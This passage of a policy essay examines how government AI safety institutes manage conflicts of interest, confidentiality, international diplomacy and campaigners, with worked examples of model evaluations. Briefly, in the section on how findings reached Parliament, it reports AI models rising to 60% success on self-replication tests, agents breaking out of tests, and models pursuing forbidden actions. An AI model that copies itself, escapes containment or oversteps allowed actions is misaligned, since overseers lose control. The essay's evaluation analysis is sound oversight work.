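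Both results could apply inside one testing body. Breaking a famous model's safeguards is an excellent way for an engineer to show skill, so the hope of a job at a developer may encourage thorough work. Senior staff decide what to publish, how to word it and whether to recommend a rule. Outsiders see little of those decisions, and a future employer might be grateful for a mild one. If that is right, restrictions on moving to developers should be stricter for directors than for testers. No study has yet checked this for AI.

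The best-known recent dispute concerned Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's AI adviser. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic. They judged that he could keep both roles if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, and agreed safeguards in August.

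Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to Narayan that Clifford's "global lobbying role" and his intention to remain chair created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal, in which a person with an interest stays out of the decision. Clifford resigned on 6 September and agreed to stay until 6 November for a transition.

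The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), wrote in his reply that, under the transition terms, ARIA could agree no partnership with Anthropic while Clifford remained and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. He did not name a conflict that recusal could not solve. Nobody showed that Clifford had favoured Anthropic, and the safeguards were detailed. But they required the agency to forgo work with a leading AI company, and its chair would have had to leave the room for some of its most important business. Officials had also agreed the terms privately a month before Parliament could object.

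Governments need this movement to recruit engineers, as its defenders usually argue. Few people can test a frontier model, and most of them learned how at a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with drawing top technical people into government although it pays less than private companies, and some of them will come only if they can go back. A body that refuses anyone with a past in the industry may also end up with no leader, as the US centre did when the White House removed Collin Burns after four days over his earlier job at Anthropic. But a chair does not need to know how to break a model's safeguards, and governments can find chairs who are not about to join a developer.

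A safety body should be examined more closely if its senior staff all leave for the same company, if it shares drafts with one developer earlier than with others, or if its reports explain a company's reasons at greater length than its failures. It is also worth asking staff which beliefs of the developers' safety teams they don't share.

### Confidentiality agreements

Testers normally sign confidentiality agreements before they see an unreleased model. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report on how to defeat a safeguard can help an attacker, and a description of training methods can help a rival. The agreement becomes a problem when it also lets the company decide what the public may read.

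METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, shows that money and confidentiality are separate sources of pressure. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations directed by frontier companies' employees, though it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. Its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 still carried a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR deserves credit for printing the notice, but readers still can't tell what the report would have said without the review.

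Parliament met the same obstacle in December 2026. METR's October report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research had been published with redactions. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company declined, saying that disclosing the missing material could accelerate other developers' work. Byrne replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that this was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December. Anthropic had allowed an unfavourable finding to appear and says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but legislators could not examine all the evidence behind the finding.

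Weak access terms can mislead readers as badly as redactions can. METR's founders tested early versions of GPT-4 in 2023 but not the final one, which had improvements relevant to the abilities they were looking for. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes OpenAI's own documentation, which says that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final version. People who read only that outsiders had tested GPT-4 would have overestimated what the tests showed.

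Agreements with former employers can also restrict what a body's own staff say. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign promises never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. A safety body that hires from developers should ask each recruit about such promises, since a tester barred from criticising a company cannot report on it reliably.

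### What developers asked for in 2026

Some developers say publicly that they want stronger testing bodies. ABC News reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give more money and support to the US centre. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would eventually have power over releases, and Anthropic drafted its own bill. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier".

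The request for funding may well be sincere. A developer that wants to spend three months on safeguards fears losing customers to one that doesn't, and a competent public tester who examines both reduces that fear. Companies also have reason to avoid a catastrophe that would bring down the whole industry, and they use the faults that public testers find.

Developers also have selfish reasons to ask governments to fund voluntary testing. A well-funded voluntary tester gives legislators a reason to put off compulsory rules. Large companies can spare engineers to work with testers more easily than small rivals can. A company may also expect government testing to help it defend itself after an accident, even though the UK institute does not declare any model safe. These motives would not make the funding a waste of money.

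It is more useful to ask whether a company still supports a proposal once it becomes inconvenient than to ask about its motives. A developer gives up almost nothing by supporting more money for a voluntary centre. It shows more commitment by supporting a legal duty to submit its models, publication that it cannot veto, and tests of the models it uses only internally. By this standard, Anthropic's proposal to let the government block some dangerous models counts in its favour, and its refusal to show Parliament the full METR report counts against it. Its decision on Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence either way, because the company may have been following American instructions.

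A safety body can welcome developers' support for its budget if the legislature supplies the money and the developers attach no conditions. It should avoid joint campaigns for funding, because a director who has spent months lobbying alongside OpenAI's staff will find it harder to criticise OpenAI afterwards.

### Protections

The body should publish its access terms, except for security details. The terms should specify how many days before release the testing begins, whether testers get the final version, whether they can switch off safeguards, and who will answer their questions. They should also set out what happens if a developer wants to release a model while serious findings remain open. Publishing the terms lets each company see what its rivals have accepted, and makes it harder for a minister to describe a few days of access through a chat window as full testing.

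Developers will also want promises about security, and the incident in July gives them some justification. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) urge in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The body can agree with developers on secure rooms, logged accounts and a named person who can stop a test, so that a developer cannot raise security concerns for the first time just before a release.

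The same terms should include the right to publish. A developer might have ten working days to correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker. The body would decide which changes to accept and print the company's disagreement beside its own finding. It could delay publishing a fault that needs repair until a set date, but should publish on that date whether or not the company has finished the repair.

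An experiment in India suggests that such arrangements can change behaviour. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 polluting plants in Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment cannot show which had the most effect. An AI body could copy the second checks cheaply by asking another country's institute to repeat one test in ten.

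Cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not take certain jobs, should depend on the role they held. Testers could wait three to six months, on full pay, before joining a company whose unreleased models they have examined. Two years would be too long for them, because their knowledge would be out of date by then and many would never join the body under such a rule. A director or chair who decides what to publish could reasonably wait a year or more. New staff should sell their shares in developers and stay out of tests on a former employer's models for their first year. A chair who accepts a post at a developer should leave before the announcement. These lengths are a judgement, since no study has tested them on AI bodies.

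Finally, once a model is released, the body should disclose any refusal to give it access. Legislators learned the details about Mythos 5.1 from newspapers and a letter to a committee. A standing register would be easier to rely on. It would have one entry for each major model, such as "We asked for access on 3 August. The developer declined on 20 August and gave no reason. We have not tested this model." If another government made the decision, the entry should name that government so that the public does not blame the company. If access later returns, the entry should stay on the register, with the date testing began.

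## Representing national policy abroad

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their safety institutes. The institutes will share information on the risks and abilities of frontier models, explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, and work together on technical standards, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Governments now send their safety bodies abroad for purposes ranging from comparing test methods to defending national industry. A director has to decide which of these the body can take on without damaging trust in its tests.

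### Why governments send testers

Diplomats can negotiate text about dangerous models, but they usually need testers to judge whether a proposed test would find the danger. Testers face the same technical problems as their counterparts in other countries. A good reputation also helps. Some developers told CFG in 2024 that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

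Testers can also keep talking when relations between their governments are poor. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, saw AI safety as one of the few openings for British cooperation with Beijing. When foreign ministries discuss AI, they soon get to export controls on chips and accusations of spying. But two engineers can compare ways of measuring whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and neither government has to give anything up. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, can imagine China receiving safety warnings about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

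A government may also want its scientists to argue for national policy, because they sound more neutral than a minister. Listeners may then wonder whether the scientists' test results are also meant to support that policy.

### The American instructions

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the US centre its international tasks when he renamed it in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported. According to NIST's website, the centre must still guard against burdensome foreign regulation, help to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, assess the systems of "adversaries", and track the state of international competition. One small unit therefore helps to write the standards, argues against other countries' rules, and evaluates foreign competitors' systems.

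The centre openly represents national policy abroad. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it takes part in the international network of safety bodies to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Its partners at least know that its delegates are negotiators as well as scientists.

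Dominating standards can also be less aggressive than it sounds. The network's first joint guidance, completed in July 2026, draws most notably on a draft guide the centre had already written. The Americans spread their approach by producing a usable draft early, which any member could have done. The instructions would matter more if a partner proposed something American developers disliked, such as a compulsory delay before release. The centre's delegates would then have to oppose it as burdensome, even if the centre's testers thought it sensible.

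### China's association

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that most members were already on its list of government-linked organisations doing work like that of the British and American institutes.

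The founders of China's AI safety association seem to have had a foreign audience in mind. The association describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies around the world, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. The Paris programme called it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, and its first website was only in English, an odd choice for a body that wants to advise Chinese companies or officials.

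In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the institute's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. Four months later, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), they praised the experts it had brought together but still saw obstacles to turning the experts' ambition into influence.

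Its members could shape Chinese rules without the association being named. The newsletter AI Safety in China, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that in early 2025 national plans for technical standards mentioned frontier AI safety, and that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of safety commitments. The association was only weeks old, so it can claim little credit for either. But Chinese officials often consult senior academics privately, and outsiders would not see that advice.

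Outsiders can see other parts of the state acting in their own names. In September 2026 Chinese authorities issued version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the classification of risks and recommends safeguards. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger global governance to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo wanted the United Nations to take the main role. Two months earlier, though, China had founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN system. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

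On this evidence, the association mainly represents China abroad, where it is one channel among several. Published tests of Chinese models, or a national standard that credited its work, would be good reasons to change that view. A foreign institute can learn a lot from the association's scientists, but should not assume that an understanding with them commits any Chinese company or ministry. The institute would benefit from asking at each meeting who in Beijing will hear the results.

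### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain intends to give its institute the most ambitious diplomatic job of the three. 10 Downing Street announced that the institute's proposed standards are due before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and that Burnham wants the talks to end in a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The leaders' summit in Manchester is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

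A respected testing body is one of the few assets Britain can bring to such a negotiation, because it gives other governments a reason to listen. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that Britain cannot match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, and that its government hopes to assemble a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

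The plan gives the institute a stake in its own draft once that draft becomes Britain's negotiating text. If tests in mid-2027 showed that the standards were too weak, its staff would have to criticise both their own work and the prime minister's main foreign initiative a few months before the summit.

The choice of partners is also awkward. In its October statement on best practice, the AI Security Institute named the US centre among the technical authorities it works with. The centre can help make the standards technically sound, but it also has instructions to protect American companies from them. Excluding the Americans would not solve the problem. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on preventing loss of control, but needs both the United States and China to take part. A coalition without either would leave most frontier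 models outside the agreement.

The institute should also keep its standards distinct from other British initiatives. On 4 December King Charles launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies present. The industry backs these principles, which are not intended to shape future regulation. Foreign officials could easily confuse the two, and might then assume the companies had already approved the institute's standards.

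### The international network since 2024

Most contact between the bodies runs through a network that began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy joined the original agreement in Seoul but are not members. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute, which is to work with foreign partners on common standards. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks a more important question is what happens when the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk. The government has yet to settle this.

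In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing, and linked that science to public trust and wider adoption of AI.

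A narrower purpose makes cooperation easier. Ten governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test, and the US centre was unlikely to stay enthusiastic about a network with "safety" in its title after the word was dropped from its own name. But a network that only measures has no shared position on how much danger is acceptable.

Its early joint tests were mostly about testing methods. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in test set-up could change the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and AI agents. The members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, and completed their first full guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul that July.

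*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests in which software, often another model, marks the answers. It has useful advice for a new testing team, which should write down what it wants to measure before choosing a test, check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement, and watch for models that have seen the questions in training. The team should also try to draw out a model's full ability, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

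The guidance leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Several of these exclusions would rule out the novices' trial of Model X. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work, particularly on agents. For now, ten governments have agreed on the easier part of testing, which is a reasonable start but far from a standard that could hold back a release.

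### How far to trust American tests of Chinese models

The US centre's assessments of Chinese models are a good test of whether national advocacy damages a body's science. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) gives enough detail for outsiders to judge the method.

The testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own servers instead of relying on the service of Z.ai, its Chinese developer. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and first reproduced two of its published scores to check for mistakes. They then ran the same tests on American models, with the outer safety filters switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

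The centre combined the tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Solving a hard task therefore counts for more than solving an easy one. On the centre's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about ten times in eleven if it had 400 more points.

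The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Overall, it was about six months behind, with capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it was about four months behind and similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | Open to the public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
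|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on part of the Chrome browser) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (difficult school mathematics) | Yes | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

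The report includes results that favour the Chinese model, which matched the American ones in science and mathematics. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, and it resisted the centre's own attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as the closed American ones. However, it never refused to help build attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

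Its weakest point is PortBench, a test that the centre wrote and kept private. Z.ai claimed that the coding ability of its model, GLM-5.2, lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The centre disagreed, mainly because of the PortBench results. The gap of 19 points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Keeping the tasks private keeps them out of models' training data, but it also means that Z.ai cannot check whether they happen to favour American models.

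Outside opinions of GLM-5.2 varied with the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that its abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the running cost. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that tests by two software companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, suggested it was competitive at finding vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents. These tests came out before the centre's assessment, so they are not replies to it. They also measure different skills, since a model may find a vulnerability without being able to build a working attack on it.

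Other evidence supports the centre's broad conclusion. The UK institute, which has no orders to defend American companies, ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and found that leading open-weight models still trailed closed ones, though by less than before, according to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 465*. Two later estimates of other models also support the conclusion. The research group Epoch AI put a newer GLM model six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

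A joint test is harder to dismiss as national advocacy. In July 2026 the British and American bodies tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, about a week after its release. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3 nevertheless completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the target was deliberately vulnerable and the testers had given the model a way in (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

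Politicians took a simpler message from it. Lutnick cited "CAISI's latest report" as evidence that the United States still led. Anyone who heard only that claim would have missed the successful attack, the result that matters most to people defending a small company's network. The two bodies called their findings preliminary, and the test may have understated Kimi K3's ability, since a model that needs many steps to reach an answer can use up its allowance before it shows what it can do.

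Nobody seems to have measured how foreign governments read the centre's reports, so the expected loss of trust is reasonable to fear but has no direct evidence behind it. The documented case of officials discounting test results comes from Washington, where they did so for the opposite reason. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that tests had consistently put Chinese models behind for a year, yet American policymakers, whose fears were already settled, still believed that China was catching up or had some hidden advantage.

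If the mandate distorts anything, it is probably the choice of which models to evaluate, not the scores. Lately, all of those models have been Chinese. A customer in Kenya or Brazil who wants to compare Chinese and American models can find American scores in the comparison columns, but no equally thorough account of an American model's weaknesses.

### The case for national representation

A safety body needs its government's backing to obtain the most useful information. Bradley told CEPA that the UK institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust", and credited Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. In spring 2026 the institute was the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to examine Claude Mythos before release. A university laboratory with equally good engineers would have struggled to get the same access. This trust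 has limits, as the White House request about British testers showed in September.

Sharing everything with every partner would also be reckless. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information by how much it helps others, whether it belongs to a company, and how much harm a leak could do. The scheme would apply to Model X roughly as follows.

| Information about Model X | Who should get it | Main risk |
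|---|---|---|
| General rules for running and scoring such a trial | The whole network, by default | Very little |
| The exact tasks and prompts that drew out the ability | A case-by-case decision | An attacker could reuse them |
| The 18-point uplift, after release | A case-by-case decision | The developer may cooperate less |
| The same result before release | Trusted allies at most | A leak would help rivals and hostile states |
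| Access to the unreleased model | Trusted allies at most | Theft |

International standards may also constrain developers more than a strict national law. Suppose one country has a tenth of Model X's users and requires the laboratory screen that cuts successful novices from 30 in 100 to 14. If other countries change nothing, the average across all users falls only to 28.4. If every country agreed on a weaker screen that let 20 in 100 succeed, the average would fall to 20. A determined attacker would also avoid the strict country, making its law even less effective. Thurnherr adds that common standards reduce the temptation for developers to move to wherever the rules are weakest.

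The arithmetic assumes that countries comply and that the weaker standard does not displace stronger ones. Governments may use an international agreement as an excuse to go no further. Britain could guard against this by stating in the Manchester Compact that its standards are a minimum.

In October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries called for a new international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Such a body would have no national companies to defend, but it would need scarce engineers and secret information that governments already have. Shortly before the call, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. National institutes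 will probably do most of the work proposed for the new body for years.

### Keeping testing and negotiation apart

The simplest precaution is to have different people represent national policy and test models. A foreign ministry or policy unit should lead the delegation, and testers should attend to answer technical questions. Anyone who negotiates a standard should wait at least a year before signing assessments of the models it would affect. An institute with ten staff cannot run two teams, but it can borrow a negotiator from a ministry. Ministers may comment on a foreign model's results in their own press release after the report is published, but they should not edit the report.

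The body should also fix in advance which models it will assess. It might commit to testing, twice a year, the two most capable models from every country with a frontier developer, and to publishing all the results in the same format. American and British companies would then get the same treatment as Z.ai. The rule would also remove the suspicion that a test was timed around a summit or a trade dispute.

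Published methods help outsiders check the work. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators state the purpose and method of each test and withhold only sensitive material, such as biological or hacking data and ways around a model's safeguards. The centre's GLM-5.2 report comes close to following this recommendation. For a private test like PortBench, the body could give a sealed copy to another country's institute and ask it to repeat the test.

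In a joint test, each institute should run the test on its own servers and record its scores before seeing its partners' results, and the report should include any disagreement. Thurnherr warns that sharing everything could leave all the institutes with the same blind spots, so each should choose some of its own tasks. At least one partner should come from a country without a large frontier developer. As part of Britain's offer of expertise, its institute could train testers in other G20 countries and ask them to look for faults in its draft standards.

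If negotiation starts to affect testing, foreign partners may notice first. They may start asking for raw data instead of summaries, or stop sharing their own unpublished results. At home, a director should worry when a minister's office asks to move a publication date to suit a summit, or when delegates argue abroad against a practice that the body's testers recommend to developers. In the second case, the testers' advice should be public before the negotiation resumes, so that other countries know the delegates are presenting the government's view and not the scientists'.

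## Working with campaigners, independent researchers and the public

Even if a safety body's testers are not allowed to argue for a law, they can supply evidence to people who are free to do so. Campaigners, charities and academics all make demands of the body, some of which conflict. Its director has to decide how to help them without making the body look like part of anyone's campaign.

### What the groups want

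The Ada Lovelace Institute wants publicly funded AI safety bodies to cover more kinds of harm and to have legal powers. The institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) gave three reasons why testing a model cannot show that it is safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions. A small later change can override its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people use. Safety also depends on who uses a product and for what. The institute therefore wanted testers to work with sector regulators on products in real use. It also wanted a law giving testers access to models and their training data, and the power to block dangerous releases. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, so companies might have to pay a levy.

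The argument about use is strong for a program that sorts job applications but weaker for Model X, because many of the products built on Model X also have the ability that helps novices in the laboratory trial.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, worries more about who the testers work with. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, wrote in February 2025 that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships" (Khlaaf (2025)). She was responding to the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, and feared that superficial checks would clear unready systems for military use. A body that relies on voluntary access cannot fully meet her demand, so anyone who accepts that demand has a reason to support the legal right of access that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes.

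ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, wants governments to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it describes as autonomous AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity and beyond anyone's control. Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He would not restrict other AI development, including for defence.

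Other critics fear that safety rules will protect the largest companies from competition. Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. A safety body can cause this problem without recommending any rules, for example by giving advice that only developers large enough to assign 50 engineers to it can follow.

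These groups compete for the time of the same few testers, who can't study loss of control while they are working on voice-cloning fraud. No choice of subjects will satisfy every group, but they can all use the same published data.

### How they judged the new name

The change from "safety" to "security" in February 2025 most upset the groups concerned with social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of the remit, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with it, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". AI Now was less hostile, and Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might examine the security risks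 of military AI. The complaint lasted into December, when an MP asked ministers in a Commons debate to give safety and security equal importance (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025)).

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security" and that it had built a team to evaluate serious risks to the public, UKAuthority reported. Kyle told a Commons committee that other parts of government were dealing with bias, and that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. Hogarth's account may accurately describe most of the team's work, but it doesn't fit what the government had promised. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

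The better defence of the narrower remit comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's own argument. If the harm from a biased system depends on where an employer or a hospital uses it, a sector regulator is better placed to study that harm than a laboratory that tests general-purpose models. By contrast, a laboratory can measure how many hours an expert needs to break a safeguard, and repeat the measurement on the next model. This is a good reason to give the work on bias to another body, but not to stop it.

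It is hard to judge whether the narrower remit made the institute's work more rigorous, because there is no version of the institute that kept the old remit to compare it with. The change also seems to have been smaller than either side suggested. Ten months later, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still included results on political persuasion and emotional dependence, including the finding that more than a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The work has lasted, though the new name probably did little to protect its budget.

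### Insiders and outsiders

The political scientist Wyn Grant divided British pressure groups into insiders and outsiders in a 1978 paper. Government regards insider groups as legitimate and consults them regularly, and in return they keep confidences and ask for things that ministers might grant. Outsider groups either cannot get this recognition or do not want it, and rely on publicity. Grant also described "prisoner groups", insiders so dependent on government for money or staff that they cannot easily break with it.

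Later scholars, notably William Maloney, Grant Jordan and Andrew McLaughlin in 1994, distinguished a group's status from its strategy. The distinction matters for a group like ControlAI, which runs a public campaign, as outsiders do, but also writes legislation. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes its work with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency.

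A safety body is part of government, not a pressure group, but it faces the same trade-off as a pressure group with inside access. It must show restraint to keep its early access to models and the attention of ministers. Outsiders have no such access to lose, so they can name a company, set a deadline or demand something that ministers have already refused.

Outsiders may also make a moderate proposal look more reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights groups received more money from white donors as radical groups became more active. Something similar may have happened in Britain in September 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on the day Sobel presented a bill to ban superintelligence, the government refused to back it but was exploring narrower national security measures. Ministers may have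 planned those measures anyway.

This division of labour fails if the insiders and outsiders coordinate. A director who tells a campaign group what to ask for is campaigning, even if someone else signs the letter.

### From a finding to a bill

It is unusually easy to trace how the institute's trends survey reached Parliament. Until December 2025 the institute had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The survey then made two years of test results public. Models' success rate on self-replication tests, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests were simplified, and the institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. The survey also described a worst case in which people irreversibly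 lose control of advanced AI.

On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, put the worst case to the minister, Baroness Lloyd. In reply to another peer, she said that the institute publishes findings "so that we can all take account of them" (Westminster Brief). Three days later Lord Hunt quoted the worst case again when he opened a debate on an international moratorium, and he thanked ControlAI for its support. He quoted a description of what might happen but mentioned neither of the measured results, the rise to 60% and the lack of spontaneous attempts.

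In that debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), speakers used the institute to support three different positions. Hunt cited it in favour of a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said that "after talking with colleagues" there and at the Alan Turing Institute, his own view was that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lloyd cited its tests of more than 30 models as evidence that voluntary collaboration was "the best way to proceed". The institute had published nothing in favour of any of these positions. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, suggested that the institute could lead a national consultation because it was separate from government, although it was a unit of a ministry.

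The link to the later bill is looser. Sobel wrote in July that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in backing ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. He introduced the bill on 8 September. Mondaq (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it, and that it followed several incidents in which AI agents got out of their tests, including one in July when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The article also says that the institute's July findings on "cheating", in which models pursue forbidden or out-of-scope actions during tests, helped fuel calls for a slower pace. The institute's evidence helped make the subject respectable, but the incidents probably did more to produce a bill.

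More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then asked the prime minister to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this type rarely become law, but MPs often use them to put pressure on a government. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The pressure continued when Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November, at which he planned to call for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

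The institute gained readers from all this, and some peers wanted it to have more power. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on a statutory footing and compulsory access. But the institute also risked having its evidence read as a campaign's evidence. It can sensibly guard against this by printing the limits of a finding next to the sentence people are most likely to quote, and by correcting misuse by any side in the same way. With a record of who had cited the institute and for what, the director would have seen in January that a private chat with a peer could enter the parliamentary record as support for a position.

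### What a ban would ask of the testers

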